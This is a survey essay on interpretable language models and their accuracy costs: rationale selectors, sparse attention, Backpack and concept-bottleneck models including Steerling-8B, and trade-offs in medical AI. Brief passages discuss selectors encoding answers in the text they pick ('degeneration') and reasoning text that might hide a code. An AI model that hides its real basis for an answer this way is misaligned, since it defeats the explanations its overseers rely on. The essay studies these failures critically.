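*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) gives the usual training objective. Both networks minimise the classification loss plus penalties that keep the rationale near a chosen length and favour unbroken stretches of text. The classifier can be as complex as the designer likes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that the rationale shows which text the model uses but not how the model uses it.

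To measure how much accuracy the selection loses, Mohankumar and colleagues trained selectors for their ordinary and diversity LSTMs on the eight text-classification datasets, rewarding correct predictions and short rationales. The rationales averaged between 16 and 46 per cent of the text, or about four words of an SST sentence for the ordinary LSTM. Accuracy from the rationale alone was within 5 per cent of accuracy from the full text. This loss may be larger than the diversity penalty or word-tying caused on most datasets, but the guarantee is stronger, because an unselected word cannot contribute to the prediction. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) calls this guarantee "certification of exclusion".

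The guarantee covers the classifier but not the selector, which reads the whole text. The selector can decide on an answer and encode it in the text it selects, the same kind of shortcut that Bai and colleagues produced with attention weights. Researchers call this degeneration. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports it in most cases for the network used there, usually as a code based on position. The researchers discarded versions of the model that selected from clearly different parts of the text for different classes. Mohankumar and colleagues report no such check, so their selectors' accuracy may be inflated.

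### Remedies tested on transformers since 2025

Mohankumar et al. and Tutek and Šnajder tested only LSTMs and left more complex models to future work. Recent work on transformers has focused on sparse attention and word selection.

Sparsity has done much better there than it did in 2021, probably because of where the researchers applied it. In a transformer, attention is itself what mixes information between words, so removing connections inside the network limits the mixing at its source. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every possible connection between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed. They then continued training existing language models to use as few connections as possible while keeping the prediction loss below a target $\tau$:

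$$\min\ \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \text{loss}\le\tau$$

Here $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$. Training increases the pressure to close gates when the loss is below the target and reduces it when the loss is above.

The researchers therefore set the allowed rise in loss in advance and measured how many connections they could remove within that limit. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50, and 0.22 per cent of the connections remained. For OLMo-7B, they allowed a rise from 2.25 to 2.29, and 0.44 per cent remained. On average, the probability given to the correct next token fell by about 2 per cent for GPT-2 and 4 per cent for OLMo-7B. These drops are small, but they are not quite the unchanged performance described in the paper's summary.

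Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer on simple tasks. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads, the units that each compute one set of weights, and up to 100 times fewer connections. This helps researchers trace a network's computation, but it doesn't produce a restricted model, because the readout still receives the full final state. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accepts that performance stays close to the original and lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation.

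*Boosting Explainability* and *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) also use transformers for select-then-predict models. A looser version asks a language model to quote the evidence for its answer. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), this requirement raised accuracy on two datasets of medical evidence and health claims by 7.9 and 5.0 percentage points for GPT-4 (2023), and by 6.4 and 3.2 for Gemini 1.5 (2024). On three other datasets it made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-4 mostly did slightly better when it answered first and quoted afterwards. But both models could read the whole text throughout, so the quotation, unlike a rationale, doesn't limit what the answer could depend on.

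## Whether the restriction can work in large language models

Most large language models are transformers, which have no single attention summary to restrict. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve sets of attention weights each, so 144 sets contribute to every word it predicts. Only the first layer's weights apply to separate words. Each later layer weights vectors that earlier layers have mixed and transformed nonlinearly. By the last layer, a large weight on a word is as ambiguous as a large weight on an LSTM's hidden state.

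The readout, by contrast, is usually simple. It scores each word $y$ in the vocabulary by multiplying the final hidden state $h$ by a vector $W_y$, then applies a softmax. To make the readout interpretable, a designer has to control what goes into $h$. Some researchers build $h$ from vectors that each correspond to one word of the text, while others split it into named concepts.

### Backpack models

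Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every word in the vocabulary 16 "sense vectors", which are the same in every context. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the senses of all the words so far:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{16}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell,\qquad \text{score}_i(y)=W_y^\top o_i$$

Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the word at position $j$, and $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is its weight when the model predicts the word after position $i$. A small network computes the senses from the word alone. A transformer processes the whole text, but only to set the weights. Each sense has its own softmax across the text.

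This is arrangement 3 with 16 sums added together, and the score again splits into exact contributions. Suppose that, per unit of weight, the money sense of "bank" adds 4 to the score of "loan" and the river sense adds 3 to the score of "fish". If the money sense has a weight of 0.5 and the river sense has a weight of 0.1, "bank" contributes 2 to the score of "loan" and 0.3 to the score of "fish".

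Having several senses per word partly makes up for the restriction to positive weights. A word's overall effect can change direction when the context moves weight from one of its senses to another. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a Backpack can handle negation in this way, provided that the text contains senses with the right effects. More senses also lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. In a shortened training run, perplexity was 38.6 with one sense per word, 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. One fixed vector per word, as in the simplest form of arrangement 3, is evidently too little for general text.

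The largest Backpack used a 124-million-parameter transformer to set the weights and another 46 million parameters for the senses. Its perplexity on web text was 20.1, against 20.2 for a 124-million-parameter transformer trained on the same data, so it needed 37 per cent more parameters for about the same result. The Backpack scored higher on LAMBADA, a test of long-range context (37.5 against 34.9 per cent), but lower on BLiMP, a test of English grammar (76.3 against 81.9 per cent).

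Results from two smaller pairs of models suggest that the Backpack compares less favourably as size increases. Its lead in perplexity shrank from 2.9 to 1.0 to 0.1, and its deficit in grammar grew from 2.2 to 4.2 to 5.6 points. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Hewitt and colleagues say they don't know whether Backpacks would remain competitive at larger scales.

In return, the structure allowed edits that apply in every context. Hewitt and colleagues found that sense 10 of many profession words carried a gender stereotype. For prompts such as "My CEO said that", they compared the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" by dividing the larger by the smaller. Setting sense 10 of the profession word to zero cut the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and choosing the best reduction for each profession cut it to 2.16. A comparable edit to the ordinary transformer's word vectors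 cut its ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. They also steered generated text towards a topic by strengthening the senses related to it. In a few samples, they replaced the "Apple" component of the senses of "MacBook" with "HP", and the model then described the MacBook as an HP product.

These edits are better evidence than a heat map because they change the model and produce roughly the predicted effect. But they don't explain the weights, which still come from an opaque transformer and can themselves encode the answer. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that any architecture is inherently interpretable, and they don't claim that Backpacks are.

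### Backpacks at equal size

Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, compared models with the same total number of parameters, about 70 million. Because the sense vectors take up part of that total, the transformer inside the Backpack had 8 layers, while the standalone transformer had 14. On WikiText-103, the Backpack's perplexity was 24.60 and the standalone transformer's was 21.09.

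They then allowed negative weights, as RETAIN does, by subtracting one set of softmax weights from another:

$$\alpha_\ell=\text{softmax}(e_\ell)-\lambda_\ell\,\text{softmax}(e'_\ell)$$

The scores $e_\ell$ and $e'_\ell$ come from separate scoring functions, and training sets the strength $\lambda_\ell$. In one trained model, a financial context gave the river sense of "bank" a weight of −0.50. With the invented numbers above, that weight would lower the score of "fish" by 1.5, whereas positive weights could not lower it. The change lowered perplexity to 23.52, which closed 31 per cent of the gap. Removing all limits on the weights raised perplexity to 26.67, so some constraint seems to help training.

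To find out what caused the remaining gap, Skianis and colleagues put a nonlinear network after the weighted sum. This improved perplexity by only 0.43, or 18 per cent of that gap. An 8-layer transformer with 51 million parameters and no sense vectors had a perplexity of 23.38, almost the same as the Backpack with negative weights. They conclude that a linear readout worsens perplexity only slightly, and that most of the gap comes from using parameters for sense vectors instead of more layers.

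The 18 per cent figure measures how much a linear readout hurts performance, not the effect of withholding the hidden state, because the nonlinear network still received only the weighted sum. The comparison with the 8-layer transformer comes closer to measuring that effect, and the original Backpack did 1.22 worse despite having 19 million more parameters. Hewitt and colleagues found no such loss. The difference may be due to training length, since they also found that Backpacks take longer to train and ran 100,000 training steps, while Skianis and colleagues ran 20,000.

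At 350 million parameters, on web text, the original Backpack had a perplexity of 20.48, the version with negative weights 19.96, and a transformer of the same size 18.02. The gap to the transformer is a little narrower than at 70 million parameters, but the datasets differ.

### Named concepts and what they leave out

A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each concept on a named list is present, then predicts from those estimates alone. Most early versions for text were classifiers, and *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes several in which a language model proposed the concepts. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a strict bottleneck can discard information that the list doesn't cover. This is a serious problem for a model that writes text, because the next word depends on grammar, spelling, names and many other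 things that a list of topics leaves out.

Designers therefore add an unlabelled channel, but they then need to keep the model from relying on that channel alone. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) trains a linear classifier to detect the named concepts in the unlabelled channel, and trains the channel to make the classifier fail. This should remove any information about the concepts that a linear classifier can detect. Information encoded nonlinearly could remain, for the same reason that a linear readout can't solve the two-input example.

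The largest model of this type is Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced its release in February and called it the first interpretable model able to trace any word it generates to its input, to concepts and to training data. The company's technical report, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how it works. The model generates text by filling in blanks in blocks of 64 tokens. Before the readout, it splits the hidden state into three parts:

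$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \text{score}(y)=W_y^\top\hat k+W_y^\top\hat u+W_y^\top\varepsilon$$

The part $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, $\hat u$ is a similar sum for about 101,000 concepts that the model learned without names, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The final version uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time, so a person has at most 160 contributions to inspect.

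The split that Madsen and colleagues describe as exact is exact only because they define the residual as $h-\hat k-\hat u$. Suppose a word's score is 2, made up of 1.2 from named concepts, 0.5 from unnamed ones and 0.3 from the residual. If the concept vectors were random and contributed 7 and −3, the residual would be −2 and the sum would still be 2. The readout receives the full hidden state in both cases, so Steerling-8B is unrestricted in the sense that matters for accuracy. Removing a concept changes the output only if the residual stays at its old value.

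Whether the concepts explain the prediction therefore depends on how small the residual is. Training shrinks the residual by randomly dropping it and by making the unnamed concepts fit what the named ones miss. Another penalty discourages the named and unnamed parts from overlapping. Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute sizes of all the parts' contributions to a score and calculate the concepts' share of the total, which was 87.6 per cent before instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) and 89.3 per cent after.

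This measure can overstate how well the concepts explain a prediction, for two reasons. It counts unnamed concepts along with named ones, so it doesn't show how much of the prediction a person could put into words. It also ignores cancellation between positive and negative contributions. If the named concepts contribute 5, the unnamed ones −4 and the residual 1, the concepts' share is 90 per cent, but the final score is 2 and the residual supplies half of it.

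A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model's internal activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The objection is too strong for the last step, because the concept vectors enter the score. It is more plausible for the earlier layers, which may already have determined the word, and the concepts may only describe the result.

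Madsen and colleagues actually restricted the readout in one experiment. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version without the residual, so that the readout received only the named and unnamed concepts. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the right continuation out of four, levelled off at about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the version with the residual. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the restriction removed nearly half of the model's lead over chance. Log loss was also clearly worse throughout training. They kept the residual for this reason. A model restricted to the named concepts would presumably have done even worse.

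Direct control over concepts was also less reliable than the exact split suggests. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the hidden states and had another language model rate the generated text from 0 to 2. Before they trained the model to respond to such additions, the text scored 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for quality. Naming the concept in the prompt instead gave 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strong the addition. After this training, the scores for adding the vector rose to 1.25 and 1.06.

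### How Steerling-8B compares with ordinary models

The table compares average scores, in per cent, with those of open models of similar size from 2023 to 2025. The base models' scores are averages over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, and those of the instruction-tuned versions are averages over six.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
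| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B's base version scores 6 points below the average of the others, and its instruction-tuned version scores 12 points below. Madsen and colleagues point out that the other base models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. They also blame some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses on a poor masking schedule and too little mathematics and code in the training data. The scores show that a model with a concept layer can be reasonably capable, but not how much the layer lowers performance, because none of the other models is Steerling-8B without the layer.

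Madsen and colleagues provide better evidence by training smaller models with and without the concept layer, using a wide range of computing budgets. They report that the layer shifts the curve of performance against compute by a small, fixed amount, with no growing penalty. The layer's share of the parameters also falls quickly as models grow, from about 89 per cent in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone to 4 per cent in Steerling-8B, because the list of concepts stays the same length. Both findings are encouraging for anyone who wants to label a language model's hidden state. But these models all kept the residual, so the findings don't apply to a readout limited to concepts.

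The same applies to *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by the same company. Its model, PRISM, explains each predicted word by a few prototypes, vectors that training keeps close to groups of similar passages in the training data. PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters matched or beat ordinary models of the same design, or came within 2.5 percentage points of them on average. This small loss shows that training the prototypes does little harm. But because PRISM also has a residual that restores the full hidden state, the results don't show what would happen if the readout received only the prototypes.

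### Answering only from text the model has written

The summary can also be a piece of text. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out its reasoning about a question and then answer from that text alone. They compared it with a similarly trained version that could still see the question. The restricted model scored 57.1 per cent against 63.3 on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 55.5 against 68.7 on a broad test of knowledge (MMLU) and 79.9 against 78.6 on science questions (ARC-Challenge). Across five tests, it scored 3.6 points lower on average. Corrupting the text also hurt the restricted model's predictions more, which suggests that it relied more heavily on the text. But the text could simply state or encode an answer that the model had reached in some other way. Viteri and colleagues argue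 that a hidden code is unlikely, because training kept the writing close to ordinary language and other models, even GPT-2, could use it. This is fair evidence against a hidden code, but it doesn't rule out an answer stated in plain words, which GPT-2 could use just as well.

### The costs in a common form

The table separates designs that limit what the last step receives from those that only label what it receives. To make perplexities comparable, it gives the relative fall in the geometric average probability of the correct next token, which is one minus the ratio of the two perplexities.

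| Source | Parameters | What the last step receives | Compared with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | 170M | Sum of senses | Transformer, 124M | 37% more parameters, 5.6 points on grammar |
| Skianis and colleagues, positive weights | 70M | Sum of senses | Transformer, 70M | 14% lower probability |
| Same, negative weights allowed | 70M | Sum of senses | Transformer, 70M | 10% lower probability |
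| Same, positive weights | 350M | Sum of senses | Transformer, 350M | 12% lower probability |
| Same, negative weights allowed | 350M | Sum of senses | Transformer, 350M | 10% lower probability |
| Madsen and colleagues, no residual | 1.5B | Named and unnamed concepts | Same model with residual | About 5 points on HellaSwag |
| Viteri and colleagues | 8B | Text the model wrote | Same model with the question | 3.6 points on average |
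| Ley and colleagues | 130M to 1.6B | Full hidden state, partly labelled | Ordinary models of the same design | At most 2.5 points on average |
| Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B | 8B | Full hidden state, partly labelled | No matched model | 4% of parameters, loss of score unknown |

The number of extra parameters can be a misleading measure of overhead. In very small models, it depends mostly on how the design treats the remainder. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) lists designs with 4.9 to 9.8 million parameters built on the same 4.2-million-parameter language model. Training can also take much more compute than the parameter count suggests. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports that its 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 6.7 times as many training tokens as an ordinary transformer to reach about the same loss. Each token also took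 1.2 to 2.1 times as long across the sizes tested, so training would take roughly 8 to 14 times as long overall. The 205-million-parameter model needed 9.4 times as many tokens, so the penalty may shrink with size, but two sizes are too few to establish that.

### What is unknown at the scale of leading models

The largest Backpacks in these tests, the closest relatives of RETAIN among these models, had only 350 million parameters, and the largest concept model without a residual had 1.5 billion. The extra parameters will probably matter less in larger models. The network that produces a Backpack's senses grows with the square of the vector length, while the transformer grows with that square times the number of layers, so the sense network takes up a smaller share of a deeper model. The loss of accuracy may not shrink in the same way, since it hardly changed between 70 and 350 million parameters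 for Backpacks with negative weights.

The tests also cover a narrow range of abilities, mostly next-word prediction and answering short questions. A small average loss on these tests could hide a large one on long proofs or programs, where one wrong step can spoil the result. Viteri and colleagues' results already range from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 13.2, depending on the test.

Long outputs also make the explanations harder to follow. A Backpack's explanation covers one word at a time, and after a text of 512 tokens with 16 senses each, the next word has 8,192 contributions. Many of these come from words the model wrote earlier. To explain a long answer's conclusion, a person would have to trace those words back in turn, through thousands of predictions whose weights come from an opaque transformer.

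## How the accuracy cost is weighed against the explanation

A hospital that replaces an unrestricted model with one that answers only from its attention summary will usually get slightly more wrong predictions, along with an explanation for each prediction. The hospital can recover the lost accuracy if the explanations help doctors catch at least as many errors as the restriction adds.

### A break-even calculation

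Suppose an unrestricted model errs in 10 per cent of cases and a restricted one in 11 per cent. Among 1,000 patients, the unrestricted model makes 100 wrong predictions and the restricted one makes 110. If a doctor reviews the restricted model's predictions, the explanations must lead her to correct 10 of the 110 errors, or about 9 per cent, to match the unrestricted model's accuracy.

She will probably also overrule some predictions that were correct. Let $e_u$ and $e_r$ be the error rates of the unrestricted and restricted models, $c$ the share of errors she corrects and $w$ the share of correct predictions she wrongly overrules. The error rate after her review is

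$$e_r(1-c)+(1-e_r)\,w$$

which equals $e_u$ when

$$c=\frac{(e_r-e_u)+(1-e_r)\,w}{e_r}$$

If she overrules 1 per cent of the 890 correct predictions, she adds about 9 errors, so she has to catch 17 per cent of the wrong predictions instead of 9 per cent. The table gives the share she must catch for other error rates. Its last row uses real results from Wu and colleagues, who used the plain recurrent network and RETAIN to predict length of stay in MIMIC-IV.

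| Errors, unrestricted | Errors, restricted | Must catch, no correct predictions overruled | Must catch, 1% overruled | Must catch, 5% overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 33% | 66% | Impossible |
| 10% | 11% | 9% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 15% | 33% | 39% | 62% |
| 30% | 31% | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| 54.3% | 56.6% | 4% | 5% | 8% |

The less often a model errs, the harder it is to make up for an extra percentage point of error. In the first row, a doctor who overrules 5 per cent of the restricted model's correct predictions adds more errors than the model made, so the total rises even if she catches all of the model's errors.

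The calculation so far assumes that nobody reviews the unrestricted model's predictions, but the doctor would question some of those too. If she corrects a fifth of its 100 errors from her own knowledge, 80 remain. To get the restricted model's 110 errors down to 80, she would have to correct 30. The explanations must therefore raise the share of errors she corrects from 20 to 27 per cent, even if she never overrules a correct prediction.

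The formula counts all errors equally, although missing a case of heart failure may do far more harm than a false alarm. It also requires error rates, which depend on how high a risk must be before the hospital acts, and an AUC doesn't specify that threshold. RETAIN's typical loss of about 0.01 in AUC therefore has no single break-even point.

### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

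An explanation can also help many patients at once by exposing something misleading that the model has learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard example. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

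Another system in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent these patients home.

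The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they chose logistic regression because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also get more aggressive treatment and so look safer than they are.

This kind of error does not show up in a break-even calculation based on test results. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so a low predicted risk for asthma patients counted as correct. Repairing the model would probably lower its measured accuracy slightly.

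Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

$$\text{score}=b+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

A person can inspect every term as a graph. The model's AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods based on many decision trees. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model achieved most of the same improvement. It also learned to treat asthma as protective, which a doctor could fix by deleting or redrawing the asthma term. Two more graphs looked suspicious because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Neither pattern was noticed in the original project.

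The benefit would be less certain with RETAIN, which has no single asthma term. A code's contribution changes from patient to patient, and the networks that set the weights can make its effect appear under another code, as in the example of kidney disease and the blood-pressure check. RETAIN's structure may help a hospital find a false lesson, but it offers little extra help in repairing it. Setting the vector for asthma to zero removes the code from the whole model, but deleting an input from an unrestricted network does the same, and in both models the codes for asthma drugs might carry the same information.

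### A sequence model that echoed its doctors

Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019) ran into a related problem in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, when they trained LSTMs on intensive-care records to predict, for each day of a stay, whether a patient would have sepsis, have a heart attack or receive the antibiotic vancomycin. The AUCs for the next day were 0.876, 0.823 and 0.833. Each of more than 200 input variables had its own attention weights across the days of the stay. The weights multiplied the inputs before they entered the LSTM, and the readout still used the hidden state, so these models were unrestricted.

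Many of the large weights fell on things the doctors had done. For a patient who had a heart attack, they fell on nitroglycerin, which doctors give to treat one. For a patient who needed vancomycin, they fell on another antibiotic and a drug that raises blood pressure. Kaji and colleagues concluded that a model based on such inputs would only reflect the doctors' own assessments. The model could have an excellent AUC without giving doctors new information.

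This is a good argument for looking inside a model but a weak one for restricting it, since attention weights in an unrestricted network were enough to raise the suspicion. The weights could not confirm the suspicion, and they did not show whether a drug raised or lowered the predicted risk.

The heat maps also led to some doubtful explanations. The sepsis model gave large weights to two drugs that lower blood pressure. Kaji and colleagues suggest that doctors often give these drugs to patients whose blood pressure sepsis has already lowered, but doctors would normally withhold them from such patients. Heat maps are risky evidence because it is easy to find a medical reason for almost any highlighted variable.

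### The case for tested accuracy

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should put tested accuracy before explanation. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) summarises his argument before disagreeing with it. London's argument is that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood, but patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. Less accurate models put patients at risk, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless firm evidence shows that some other benefit makes up for the risk. Applied to the break-even calculation, this means that anyone who accepts the extra errors has to show that doctors will catch enough of them.

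The pneumonia example is weaker evidence against this view than it first appears, because the model correctly predicted who would die under the care that hospitals were giving. The mistake would have been to use it to predict who would die without that care. Caruana (2022) concedes this in slides for a talk. He describes the unrepaired model as correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

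A careful hospital could have foreseen the general problem, since every outcome in the records came after treatment. But it could not have known from that alone which patients were affected, whereas the readable model pointed to those with asthma, lung disease or chest pain. So the example still supports readable models, though more for checking what a prediction means than for making it accurate.

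Hatherley and colleagues reply to London mainly by distinguishing a model's accuracy from its benefit to patients. A prediction helps a patient only through what doctors do with it, and they may ignore a model they don't understand. Doctors also want different things from a model. In one study the paper cites, some pathologists wanted it to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge and did not think it had to be very accurate for that. Hatherley and colleagues also cite Rudin's argument that explanation may not require giving up any accuracy. They conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy could itself be lethal.

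The reply shows that better test accuracy doesn't guarantee better health. But neither do explanations, which also help patients only if doctors use them well. Hatherley and colleagues show that a less accurate model could produce better outcomes, but they don't show that any such model has done so.

The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect, because doctors trust a drug for its effects on patients, while a model's test accuracy measures only how well it predicts old records. The asthma rule would pass that test. A trial comparing patients treated with and without the model would be closer to the evidence for a drug. London also wants such trials, so the two sides disagree more about what to do before the results are available than about what evidence they need.

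How much accuracy is worth giving up for an explanation also depends on whether anyone reviews the model's output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Explaining the unrestricted model afterwards

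A hospital could also keep the more accurate model and compute post-hoc explanations for it. This option gives up no accuracy, so it is harder for the restricted model to beat. With the error rates of 10 and 11 per cent used above, if post-hoc explanations let doctors correct a fifth of the unrestricted model's errors, the restricted model's explanations must again let them correct 27 per cent of its errors to match that result.

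Several medical critics doubt that post-hoc explanations are worth much. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, dispute the expectation that explanations will win health workers' trust and make decisions transparent. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to the usual method, which fits a second, simpler model to the original model's predictions. Because the simpler model is only an approximation, its reasons may not be the original model's, and doctors may gain only what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". A tiny change to the input can also produce a very different explanation, and after a mistake the explanation may hide the cause.

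These objections apply less to RETAIN, because its contributions come from the same calculation as the prediction. But Babic and colleagues use "interpretable" to mean something like a linear model or a small decision tree, and they say that requiring such models would mean giving up deep learning. RETAIN falls somewhere in between. A doctor who studies its contributions without knowing why the networks produced those weights could also overestimate how well she understands the prediction.

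Babic and colleagues argue that requiring a reasonably faithful explanation for every prediction would push developers away from functions that are hard to approximate, which they expect would reduce accuracy on images and genetic data. They would rather regulators asked for clinical trials of the riskier devices. They make an exception for rationing, such as deciding which kidney patients get scarce dialysis machines. Fairness there requires rules and reasons fixed in advance, so they would accept a less accurate model that is transparent from the start. RETAIN would be a poor fit because nobody can say in advance how much a given diagnosis will count for the next patient.

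They also suggest letting doctors change the inputs and rerun the model, which does not reduce accuracy and would expose the hidden effect in the kidney disease example.

### Built-in scores against integrated gradients

Meng, Trinh and colleagues compared built-in and post-hoc explanations of the same model (*Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, 2022). They trained five networks to predict deaths in hospital from the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive-care stays, with 164 features at each hour. One was Guo and colleagues' IMV-LSTM, which keeps a separate hidden state for each variable and uses attention weights that serve as built-in importance scores. The IMV-LSTM was also the most accurate of the five, with an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.939 for a transformer and 0.938 for an ordinary LSTM.

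Nobody knows the true importance of each feature, so Meng and colleagues used a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain").

1. An explanation method ranks all the values in each patient's record by importance.
2. The researchers replace the top 10 per cent with uninformative values, namely each feature's average in the training data. They do this in both the training and the test records.
3. They train the network again on the altered records and measure its performance.
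4. They repeat this for 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on up to 100, and plot performance against the share removed.

A good ranking puts the useful information first, so removing information in that order makes performance drop quickly and the area under the curve is small. Without retraining, the network might do badly just because the altered records differ from those it was trained on.

Integrated gradients, one of the post-hoc methods, moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the patient's actual record and adds up the effect of each feature along the way. Another, ArchDetect, starts from a baseline of zeros and measures how much the output changes when a single feature takes its actual value. The table gives the areas for IMV-LSTM under two measures of performance, and lower areas are better.

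| Ranking | Area, using precision–recall | Area, using AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.669 | 0.915 |
| Built-in scores | 0.533 | 0.892 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.465 | 0.863 |
| ArchDetect | 0.382 | 0.805 |

The built-in scores ranked the features clearly better than chance, but integrated gradients ranked them better, and ArchDetect better still. Among the twelve methods tested on this model, the built-in scores came sixth on the first measure and ninth on the second. Some post-hoc methods, including one that shuffles each feature between patients, did no better than chance.

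The test shows whether the highly ranked values hold information that a newly trained network can't find elsewhere, not whether the original network used them. If two blood tests carry the same information and the original network relies on one, a new network trained without that one will perform almost as well, even though the ranking was right to place it high. This limitation affects all the methods, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The result also applies only to attention weights, and RETAIN's contributions might do better.

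Post-hoc explanation also worked about as well on a model without the restriction. For the transformer, the area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.662 with a random ranking to 0.379 with ArchDetect's ranking, nearly the same drop as for IMV-LSTM. ArchDetect also showed that the networks relied on demographic features, which led Meng and colleagues to check whether the models treated groups of patients unfairly. A post-hoc explanation can therefore prompt the same kind of investigation as the asthma rule did.

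The choice of explanation method matters a lot, however. On a convolutional network, the best gradient-based method reduced the area only from 0.605 to 0.581. A hospital would have to test its method on its own model, and the removal test requires retraining the network many times.

### What people choose when asked

The extra errors affect patients, so their preferences count too. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and debating. Jurors voted for one of three systems in each of four uses of AI. The first system fully explained its decisions but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was as accurate as the expert and partly explained its decisions. The third was more accurate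 than the expert but gave no explanation.

| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly of lives saved and kidneys not wasted. One compared a transplant match to a lottery win, where you only need to know that you won. In the cases about job applicants and offenders, jurors thought an explanation could help the person do better in future, and they worried more about biased data. Van der Veer and colleagues therefore argue against a law entitling people to an explanation of every AI decision, because it could sometimes force them to accept less accurate decisions than they want.

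The kidney vote conflicts with Babic and colleagues' view that transparency matters most in rationing. Many jurors considered the most accurate system the fairest, but one objected that the data would favour people who were already healthier. This is close to the asthma problem, because there is no record of how patients too ill for a transplant would have done with one.

Doctors may feel differently. In a survey that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but they didn't have to give up any accuracy for it.

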